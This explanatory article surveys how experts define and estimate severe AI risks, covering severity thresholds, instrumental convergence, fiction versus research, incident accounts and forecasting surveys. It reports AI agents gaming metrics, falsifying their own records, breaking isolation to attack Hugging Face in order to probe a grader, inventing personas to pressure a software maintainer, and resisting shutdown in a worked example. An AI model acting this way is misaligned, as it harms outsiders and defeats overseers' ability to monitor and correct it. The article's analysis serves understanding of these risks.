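# Expert Views on How Severe the Risks of Advanced AI Could Be

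## How the severity of harm from AI is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks which usually take human intelligence, such as writing, programming or planning. Researchers, forecasters and governments broadly agree that AI can do harm, but disagree about how severe the harm could be. Some expect mainly social disruption from lost jobs, fraud and false information. Others fear that people will lose control of AI systems, suddenly or gradually. Some think that building machines far more capable than humans would probably lead to human extinction. Much of this disagreement is about technology and society, but differing definitions add to it. For example, California's legislators and a large expert study both use the word "catastrophic", but the death tolls they apply it to differ by a factor of 20,000.

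### Basic terms

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code runner or an account. A chatbot acts as an agent when it compares fares, fills in the booking form and pays for a flight, but not when it only answers a question about flights. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, add that an agent works "with little to no human oversight". Its mistakes can therefore take effect before anyone sees them.

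Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, though definitions differ on exactly how much. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It defines AGI as AI that performs at human level or better on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". Casper and colleagues require this only for most cognitive work, so a forecaster could expect AGI years earlier under their definition. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

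Misalignment occurs when a system's goals or behaviour differ from what its developers or users intended. For example, an agent told to make a failing software test pass might delete the test. Misuse occurs when people deliberately use AI to cause harm, and the system may be working exactly as designed.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act against their wishes. Bengio and colleagues also describe a passive form, in which people rely on AI for so many important decisions that they gradually lose control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) criticizes the existing literature for often leaving "control" undefined. It also argues that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it.

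Wide and almost irreversible spread does not determine how much harm follows. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of Bengio's review, draws a comparison with computer viruses, which have long spread in large numbers and almost irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse.

### A ladder of severity

Five rungs cover most of what people mean when they talk about harm from AI.

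The lowest level of severity is social disruption, which harms many people but leaves society working. For example, a firm automates a clerk's job, or a pensioner sends her savings to a caller who has cloned her grandson's voice. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a guide to the expert study mentioned above, distinguishes false information that AI systems spread inadvertently from deliberate disinformation campaigns, and includes both job losses and declines in job quality.

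The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) defines a major harm event as an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage. LEAP is a recurring survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people selected for their accuracy on short-range forecasting questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panel members most often expected these events to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. For example, a faulty control system that cut power to a city's hospitals during a heatwave could qualify.

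A global catastrophe is an event or process in which more than 10% of humanity, now over 800 million people, dies within five years. A common example is a pandemic started by someone who designed the pathogen with AI's help. The 1918 influenza pandemic would not qualify, since it killed 50 to 100 million people, according to figures cited in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025). Grey and Segerie also set their threshold for "catastrophic" at roughly 10% of the world's people, but they count people affected rather than people killed, so their definition includes mass unemployment and the surveillance of whole populations.

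In permanent disempowerment, humans survive but permanently lose the ability to decide their own future. Governments and companies might hand decisions to AI systems one at a time until no institution could take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that this need not begin with a disaster and could coexist with material prosperity. They do not count delegation as disempowerment if people keep effective decision rights and a realistic way to revise the arrangement.

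At the top is extinction, the death of all humans.

Events need not climb the ladder in order. A society could be permanently disempowered without a single violent death. Sienicki and Sienicki also list a neighbouring outcome, irreversible collapse, in which survivors lose the capacity to restore a viable civilisation. Whether extinction belongs on the top rung is open to dispute, since Grey and Segerie describe possible futures with more suffering than all of human history has contained, which would be worse than extinction on many ethical views. Evidence for any rung is not yet evidence for a higher one. For example, someone who shows that AI could black out a continent still has to explain why the survivors would fail to recover before concluding that the collapse would be irreversible.

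### Thresholds in use

Legislators and researchers have each drawn their own lines. In the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), a law covering developers of AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, "catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must have done one of three things:

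- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

An earlier draft, which a committee of the California State Assembly analysed, set the threshold at more than 100 people. Legislators later lowered it to 50, although nothing about AI had changed.

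Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, set a much higher bar for "catastrophic". In late 2025 they ran a Delphi study, a method in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise. Their 272 experts rated 24 risks on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), across ten areas of harm including physical injury, privacy and democratic norms. One to 99 casualties counted as "substantial", the middle of the scale, so an accident that killed 60 people could be rated only substantial in the study and still count as catastrophic under California law.

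Two older projects focused on the most severe outcomes. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast disasters of many kinds. Its organisers counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction. In the 2023 survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AI researchers gave their probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That wording combines two levels of severity, so a respondent who expects everybody to die can give the same answer as one who expects people to live in comfortable captivity.

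| Source | Name of the harm | Threshold | Time frame or condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State of California, SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Single incident of a listed kind |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP | Major harm event | At least 50 deaths, or $100 billion in damage | One event, before the end of 2050 |
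| Saeri and colleagues, Delphi study | Catastrophic harm | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale intangible harm | Late 2025 to late 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP | Global catastrophe | Deaths of more than 10% of humanity | Deaths within five years; forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 |
| Hadshar, 2022 tournament | Catastrophe | Deaths of more than 10% of humanity | Deaths within five years |
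| Hadshar, 2022 tournament | Extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people left | Forecasters gave probabilities by date |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | Extinction or disempowerment | "Similarly permanent and severe"; no number | No date in two versions of the question, 100 years in a third |

These thresholds differ widely in their ratio of financial damage to deaths. The ratio is $2 billion per death in LEAP's definition, $20 million per death or serious injury in California's, and $100,000 per death in the Delphi study. In the Delphi study, a financial crash that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would therefore fall in the same class as a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues concede that their anchors may not match one another, and suggest that a permanent slide into authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

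Definitions based on a single event also miss harm that accumulates. The Forecasting Research Institute cites figures showing that Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, whether or not AI was involved. At that rate, losses would exceed $100 billion in five years, even if no single fraud came close to the threshold for a major harm event.

### Existential risk

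The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risk in 2002 as a threat that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord described existential risks as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". If such a threat comes true, the result is called an existential catastrophe.

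Both definitions include outcomes that people survive, because both philosophers are concerned with the future that humanity would lose. Extinction would close off every possible future, and an unrecoverable collapse or a permanent worldwide tyranny would close off nearly all of them. A plague that killed half of humanity would not be existential if the survivors could rebuild, but a permanent tyranny would be, even if it were peaceful. Bostrom later plotted harms on a grid by their reach (from one person to almost all future generations) and their intensity (from barely noticeable to "crushing"), with existential risks at the high end of both.

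Whether disempowerment counts as an existential catastrophe is less settled. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) counts the permanent and unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans as one, but grants that someone optimistic about the future AI systems would build could see much less loss in it. The meaning of humanity's "potential" is also unclear. If it means the best future still open to humanity, then a wonderful future remains open even under a totalitarian regime, because the regime could choose it at any time, even though it almost certainly never will. Carlsmith compares this to the sense in which anyone is free to jump out of a window.

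For one of its projects, the Forecasting Research Institute defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. The researchers left out unrecoverable dystopia because they had struggled to find a satisfactory test for it. The project's probabilities therefore exclude any future in which large numbers of people live comfortably but have no say over what happens to them.

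### How bad, how likely, how soon, how reversible

Arguments about AI often fail to separate these four questions. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, so "a serious risk" can mean a likely but minor harm or an unlikely but disastrous one. Survey results have the same ambiguity. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 86% of respondents said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, but the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether respondents thought it especially disastrous or especially likely.

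A probability of catastrophe is also hard to interpret without a date. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median LEAP expert put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe, if AI progresses rapidly, at 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100. Quoted separately, the two figures would give very different impressions of the same view. People often state their P(doom), an informal term for their probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe, without giving a date or defining the catastrophe. If two people both say 10%, one may mean extinction within a decade and the other a tyranny centuries from now.

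Reversibility is distinct from severity, though the two are easy to confuse because the worst outcomes on the ladder are permanent. Small harms can be permanent too. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot recall the copies, even if they do little damage. Some enormous harms allow recovery, which for Sienicki and Sienicki requires only enough capacity for a viable human future, not the rebuilding of today's institutions. Grey and Segerie use irreversibility to distinguish existential risks from catastrophic ones, because a society that survives a disaster can learn from it.

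Some researchers give improbable disasters a high priority because their expected harm, which is probability multiplied by severity, can be large. Suppose an AI accident has a 90% chance of happening this decade and would kill 1,000 people. Its expected toll is 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 deaths. A global catastrophe with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 10% of 8 billion people has an expected toll of 0.001 × 800,000,000 = 800,000 deaths, almost 900 times as many. The gap is larger still for extinction if the toll includes the future generations who would never be born.

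The objection to this calculation is that the one-in-a-thousand probability is a guess. Accident records might support the 90% figure, but there are no records of AI catastrophes. If the probability were one in ten million, the expected toll would drop to 80 deaths, below that of the ordinary accident. With stakes this large, a small change in the guess can change which risk appears worse. Saeri and colleagues say their own study's figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The calculation also leaves out what prevention would cost and whether it would work.

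A government that declines to estimate the chance of catastrophe and spends nothing on prevention is still acting as if the chance were negligible, which is also a guess. It is probably more useful to calculate how likely the catastrophe would have to be for the two expected tolls to be equal. In this example that chance is about 1 in 890,000, and people can then argue about whether they have good reason to think the actual chance is lower.

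## Rogue robots in fiction and the risks researchers describe

Many people first meet the idea of dangerous AI in stories about robots that turn on their makers. Researchers who worry about loss of control instead describe a capable system that pursues the wrong goal and evades the people supervising it. The two scenarios partly overlap, but a good argument that killer robots are implausible may not address the researchers' argument.

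### Three stories and what they assume

The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour, in his 1920 play *R.U.R.* In the play, a factory makes artificial workers out of synthetic flesh, and governments buy them as soldiers. A scientist at the factory makes some of the robots more human, and one of these declares that he wants to be master over people. The robots eventually revolt and kill everyone except one builder.

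In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a computer called HAL 9000 runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter. HAL reports a fault that the astronauts cannot find. When they discuss disconnecting it, HAL kills all but one of the crew, and the survivor shuts it down. In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), an American defence computer called Skynet starts a nuclear war and hunts the survivors. It sends a robot with human skin back in time to murder the resistance leader's mother.

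The popular image draws on all three and makes several assumptions:

- the dangerous machine has a body, usually a humanlike one;
- it is conscious;
- it hates people or resents serving them;
- there is a single enemy that everybody can identify;
- people can fight a war against it, and perhaps win.

The stories fit this list less well than their posters do. HAL has no body apart from the ship, and it says it kills the astronauts because they would endanger the mission. Skynet attacks because it classes all humans as a threat. In both plots the machine attacks people who might stop it, which is closer than hatred to what researchers worry about.

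Culture also partly explains the image of the hostile robot. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) announced a review that the society, Britain's national academy of sciences, carried out with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The reviewers asked why Western stories mostly feature hyper-aggressive machines like the Terminator, while Japanese fiction more often presents a friend or a tool, such as the robot cat Doraemon. If engineering explained the difference, countries that build similar robots would probably tell more similar stories about them. The reviewers also criticised the hypersexualised AI of films such as *Ex Machina*.

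A year earlier, the Royal Society (2017) objected that the dominant stories are about humanlike AI, whereas many real systems are distributed and are part of larger ones. Its examples were software that helps doctors detect breast cancer and software that speeds up the emergency response to floods. If the cancer software goes wrong, the hospital misses some tumours without anyone seeing a villain.

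Stories may also affect the technology. *From Homer to HAL* (2019), a University of Cambridge feature on 3,000 years of such tales, includes a suggestion that more varied stories could influence research and the language and data used to build AI systems. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, including a century of fiction about machines that turn on people. It is unclear how much this fiction changes a model's behaviour.

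### The argument from capability and misaligned goals

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* advises policymakers to consider what a highly capable model will do with "a difficult goal, some autonomy, and imperfectly enforced constraints", as well as what a criminal could ask a model to do.

**A capable system pursues a goal that differs from what people wanted.** Developers cannot write down everything they care about, so they train systems on things they can measure, such as test results or reviewers' ratings. A system can learn to score well on these measures without doing what developers wanted. "Goal" here describes behaviour, so a system has a goal if it keeps finding new ways to reach the same result when something blocks the old ones.

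More intelligence does not necessarily fix the problem. Bostrom argues in his "orthogonality thesis" that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a system could understand exactly what its developers meant and still pursue something else. He claims only that such combinations are possible, and developers who train models on human writing and feedback may well make the bad ones rare.

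AI failures can become more serious even as they become rarer. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, said its Mythos Preview model appeared to be both the best aligned it had produced and the one that posed the greatest alignment-related risk. The Institute for Security and Technology considers this one of the most important admissions in the model's documentation. Both can be true because people trust a more capable model with harder work and wider access, so each lapse can do more damage even if it misbehaves less often.

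**Many goals give a system reason to keep its access, gain resources and avoid correction.** The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced goal-seeking systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers counteracted the tendency. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom developed this into "instrumental convergence", the idea that very different final goals lead to the same useful intermediate steps. An agent trying to cure a disease and one trying to win at chess can both use more computing power, and neither can succeed if someone switches it off.

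Suppose an agent scores 1 for finishing a task and 0 for failing. It has a 90% chance of finishing if it keeps running, but its operators may switch it off early, with probability *q*. The agent could disable the off switch, but the effort would lower its chance of finishing to 89%. Leaving the switch alone has an expected score of 0.9 × (1 − *q*), and disabling it has an expected score of 0.89. Disabling the switch therefore scores better once *q* exceeds about 1.1%, even though the calculation includes no fear of death. If the operators subtract 0.1 points for tampering, the threshold rises to about 12%, but the penalty only works if they notice the tampering.

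In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a version of instrumental convergence for simplified environments. When an environment has certain symmetries, the best strategy for most possible reward functions keeps more options open, and being switched off removes nearly all of them. However, the theorem concerns ideal strategies, which trained models don't follow, and a trained model may have no aim that lasts beyond its current task. The best objection to instrumental convergence is probably that it predicts the behaviour of persistent planners, and developers can choose how persistent to make their systems. But customers pay for agents largely because they are persistent, which gives developers a reason to build them that way.

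**Supervisors fail to notice the behaviour or to stop it.** Agents can work faster than anyone can read their logs, and a report may simply go unread. Supervisors often see only the finished result, and the system's own account of how it produced that result may be misleading.

None of these steps requires consciousness. A chess program gives up its queen to avoid checkmate, and people can predict that move without knowing whether the program feels anything. The steps don't require malice either, since a system that works around its supervisor may be treating the supervisor as one more obstacle. A system can send messages, copy files or spend money from an account without a robot's body, though how much physical harm software can do that way is a separate question. There may not be a single enemy, because a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Some researchers argue that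 with superintelligence these steps would probably end in extinction, but that conclusion needs additional premises.

### A letting agency with five complaints

A letting agency might give an AI agent access to its inbox, its repairs database and its tenants' complaint form. The manager tells the agent to keep open complaints below five. She wants the repairs done, but she has only asked for fewer open complaints.

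Plumbers are expensive and slow, and the agent finds that it can lower the number of open complaints by marking them as resolved once a tenant has gone two days without replying. Some tenants complain again, so the agent uses its access to the form to add a page of required questions, and fewer people finish it. The manager had planned to review the trial if complaints rose. They fall, so she extends the agent's access to a second building. The dashboard she checks every Friday shows three open complaints, while several families spend January without a working boiler.

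The agent has kept and expanded its access and avoided correction without planning to dominate anyone. A cautious manager would have caught this by calling two tenants. The scenario is more worrying when the work is too technical for such a check, or when the agent can predict which tenants she will call.

Anthropic describes a real case in which an autonomous agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts, and a human maintainer rejected it. The agent then published an article attacking the maintainer to pressure him into reversing the decision. This looks like spite, and it is also what one would expect of a system that treated the rejection as an obstacle and had been trained on much human writing about how people pressure one another.

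### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched tens of thousands of AI agents to test how well they could exploit software flaws. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside evaluation organisation METR and a Redwood Research staff member, found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within days, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

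The agents appear to have been trying to get a better score. Many had been given impossible tasks, because the flaw in question could not do what the test's designers thought it could. The agents soon worked out the answers anyway, but they believed a grader would read their work records and disqualify any answer reached in an unintended way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. As far as METR's investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check the agents were trying to get around.

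Much of what the agents did along the way fits instrumental convergence. They gathered information, recruited help and looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records METR's investigators examined contained some successful falsification, all of it on a small scale. Some agents risked failing their own tasks in order to gather information for the group. Agents also joined the attack despite recognising that it fell outside their assignment, so misunderstanding the limits does not explain their conduct.

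One agent responded to the discovery of the message board with "We've found other agents!" The line resembles one from a film about a machine awakening, but a model that has learned from human writing can produce excited sentences whether or not it feels excitement. The explanation of the attack doesn't depend on whether it does.

The investigators had more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, though they describe the agents as often unreliable. Their records were also missing a small part of the activity. The broad account of what happened is therefore more certain than any exact percentage.

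### Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, had an incident of its own that month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model overstepped in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

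The model used deception without being told to, and UK AISI concluded that it did so to solve the exercise. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. This only partly explains the behavior, because agents also went beyond what was permitted in some runs where they had everything they needed.

A more charitable explanation is that the model took the maintainer for a character in the exercise, and it did call the people it targeted "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident in a simulation. They gave the model up to 16 additional pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With more evidence, Mythos 5 became more likely to say, when they asked it separately, that an attack would harm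 a real person, but it still attacked in every sample. When they explicitly told it not to attack, it still did in 3 of 25 samples.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it concluded its approach was acceptable without properly weighing the evidence. For instance, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file. A supervisor overseeing the model by reading its reasoning will therefore find an apparently innocent justification.

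Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers questioned them separately, they said attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, behaved better, but the researchers think this may be partly because it more often recognised that it might be in a test of its alignment. It might therefore not behave as well in ordinary work.

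Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count it as evidence of a failure when a model treats its targets as unreal, because some models also describe their surroundings as simulated when they are doing real work. A sceptic can object that the model was correct, since the replays really were simulations. The researchers accept that this complicates matters, and they left another model, GPT-6 Astra, out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often.

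### What the incidents show about control

Both incidents support the claim that a system can harm outsiders while pursuing a narrow goal, without any hostility towards them. They also show supervision failing in ordinary ways. Mythos 5's unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but the institute's security staff didn't notice unusual data transfers until 28 July, when they shut everything down within an hour. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says the year's incidents had different causes but shared one failure, that nobody was monitoring the agents. That is fairly reassuring, because organisations know how to buy monitoring. Less reassuringly, UK AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier behind it.

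The incidents are much weaker evidence about catastrophe. UK AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on and switched off safety filters that customers cannot remove. It says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Its agents did not try to break out of their isolated test environment or attack the institute's own systems. At OpenAI, activity on the message board declined after many of the agents' runs ended. A loss of control would require systems that carry on after people notice and try to stop them, which neither incident tested.

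It is also unclear whether such behaviour becomes more common as models improve. In a separate analysis of cybersecurity tests, UK AISI found that every model sometimes tried to cheat, but that more capable models did not consistently do so more or less often. The institute's researchers infer that the details of training matter a great deal. If so, developers can reduce the problem somewhat, although a single lapse by a stronger model could still do more harm.

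### Where the films are partly right

Machines that kill without a person choosing each target already exist. Israel's Harpy, a small drone from the 1990s, circles an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it. *The Terminator* was less fanciful in this respect than it seemed, but it was wrong to make rebellion the source of the danger. A weapon that obeys its orders perfectly can still hit the wrong target, and a government with enough obedient machines would no longer need soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

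Some of the conditions that worry researchers also appear in the older stories. In *R.U.R.*, people have handed nearly all their work to the robots before the revolt starts. Skynet is dangerous because a government gave it command of nuclear weapons, which would be reckless even if the software were merely unreliable. HAL's crew could not tell whether their computer was mistaken or lying, and investigators had a similar difficulty with Mythos 5.

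Some critics think researchers are retelling the plot of these films without the robots. The resemblance does not show whether the researchers' argument is correct. People can check whether AI agents exceed their instructions, conceal what they have done or resist correction, and the 2026 incidents provide some evidence on the first two. The argument is most speculative when it moves from such behavior to a disaster on the scale of the films.

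### What the public fears

British surveys suggest that robots influence how people think about AI. In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) presented a nationally representative UK sample with eight common narratives about AI, four hopeful and four frightening. Only 42% of respondents could give a plausible definition of AI, and 25% thought it meant robots. Only two narratives, one in which AI makes life easier and one in which it extends life, produced more excitement than concern.

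People seem to find AI more frightening when it has a body. *Self-driving cars or predictive policing* (Rodriguez, 2017) describes a Royal Society survey in which people were more afraid of AI in household devices and self-driving cars than of AI that predicts crime or diagnoses disease. It is sensible to fear being run over by a self-driving car, but policing software can also do harm by putting an innocent person under suspicion, and that harm is harder to picture.

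Fear that AI threatened humanity's survival was common well before today's chatbots. Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) reports British Science Association findings that 36% of the public believed the development of AI threatened humanity's long-term survival, and 60% expected robots or AI programs to reduce the number of jobs within ten years. The 36% figure is hard to compare with researchers' views because it does not distinguish between different ideas of how the threat would arise, such as those of someone who imagined an army of robots and someone who had read Bostrom.

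ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports a more recent King's College London survey in which one in five people thought AI would lead to civil unrest. Bobby Duffy, who directs the university's Policy Institute, describes real concern about jobs, particularly entry-level ones, and about young people's prospects. Two-thirds of the public wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development, and more than half supported a tax on companies that replace workers with AI.

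These fears mostly fall at the lowest level of severity. They could come true without a rebellious robot or a misaligned agent, because an employer can cut jobs with software that works as intended. The public and the researchers who fear loss of control may therefore support some of the same rules for different reasons. But other rules would address only one group's concern. A tax on replacing workers would do little about an agent that hides its mistakes, and requiring companies to monitor their agents would not save a clerk's job.

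## What surveys and forecasting panels of experts report

Since 2022, several research teams have asked experts how likely AI is to cause disasters of different sizes. For extinction, or something about as bad, typical answers range from under 1% among superforecasters to 25% among people who work on preventing such outcomes. Respondents disagree less about smaller disasters. In the latest large forecasting survey, superforecasters thought a major harm event was slightly more likely than AI experts did.

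### Extinction and permanent disempowerment

The best-known survey dates from October 2023, when the research group AI Impacts and its collaborators questioned 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which appeared in a journal in 2025, reports the results. ChatGPT had been out for less than a year when the respondents answered, so the survey is best read as a record of what the field thought then.

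Each respondent received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. In the most common version, 1,321 people gave their probability that "future AI advances" would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median was 5%, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the mean as 16.2%. The higher mean suggests that a minority gave much higher numbers than the rest.

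A second version, with 661 respondents, asked how likely people's inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcomes. The median was 10%, even though this version excluded every other way AI could lead to extinction. A third version, with 655 respondents, covered only the next 100 years and had a median of 5%, the same as the first version. Across the three versions, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

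Nearly all respondents also answered a broader question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers asked them to assume that it would exist at some point and to divide 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%.

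Most of the AI researchers surveyed saw a real chance of extinction, but many of them were optimistic overall. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers came to expect powerful AI sooner but did not become more worried about the worst outcome. The year by which they saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, while the mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. The median was 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still described the results as coming soon, so the 2023 figures appear to be the latest in the series.

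Other surveys from those years also showed disagreement among researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites a 2019 survey in which 524 researchers gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 2%. In a 2022 survey of 327 computational linguists, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed.

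In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, participants made forecasts and then tried to change one another's minds. Superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for AI experts, 2% for specialists in nuclear and biological risk, and 4.75% for people who study existential risk in general. Months of argument did little to narrow the gap between the superforecasters and the experts.

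The size of this gap is uncertain because some of the groups were small. The 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly, running from 0.10% to 0.75% for superforecasters and from 0.49% to 10% for AI experts. People who cite the tournament sometimes quote only one of its groups. For example, Saeri and colleagues say that the tournament's forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, which is the AI experts' figure and about eight times the superforecasters'.

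The highest expert estimates come from people who work on these risks. In February 2026, organisers surveyed attendees of that year's Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of prominent figures in AI safety and related fields. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median probability of 25%, and a mean of 34%, for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. These estimates may include causes other than AI. The median respondent thought AGI was at least 50% likely by 2033.

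Audiences can be even more worried. Before a public event at Harvard University, researchers asked attendees a version of the most common AI Impacts question. The median answer fell in the 40–60% range, and the mean was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to self-selection, since people who expect a catastrophe have more reason to attend. The researchers also changed the question slightly and offered ranges instead of letting people write in a number. The result shows how much survey answers can depend on who responds, though these were not expert forecasts.

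The research organisation Epoch AI reports that three-quarters of participants in an exercise to forecast AI's progress during 2025 gave more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Epoch describes them, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals whose views are fairly common in the AI safety community. Their median forecasts on tests of AI research and development skills were mostly accurate, which is some reason to trust their sense of near-term progress. But predicting next year's test scores is very different from predicting how society will cope with machines that outperform everyone.

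### Disasters that kill more than a tenth of humanity

Participants in the 2022 tournament also estimated the probability of a global catastrophe from AI by 2100. The median was 12% among experts and 2.13% among superforecasters. The experts' median for extinction was 3%, about a quarter of their median for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' was less than a fifth of theirs. This suggests that both groups expected most AI catastrophes to leave survivors.

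LEAP has more recent forecasts. In its ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panel members to forecast a global catastrophe caused by AI under different assumptions about progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at both intellectual and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities:

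| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is correct for 2050 and 2100. The increase by 2030 is more than twelvefold, because the experts saw almost no chance of a catastrophe by then if progress is slow.

Each row assumes a particular speed of progress, so neither is a forecast of what will happen. Someone who thought the two scenarios equally likely, and ruled out anything in between, would put the chance by 2100 at 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%. Someone who was sure progress would be rapid would say 10%. Two people can therefore agree about how dangerous each scenario would be and still give different overall estimates.

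In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether harm would reach the 10% threshold. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and push governments to require protections.

The median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if progress is rapid. The institute also calculated AI's share of that risk for each respondent, and the median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Forecasters who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming part of nearly every route to disaster. For instance, if military software gave a false warning of a missile attack and a nuclear war followed, they could count the war as an AI catastrophe. Those who gave AI a smaller share thought the main non-AI dangers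 were substantial on their own.

### Smaller disasters and social damage

LEAP experts gave a median probability of 62% that a major harm event would happen before the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70%, and members of the public gave 35%.

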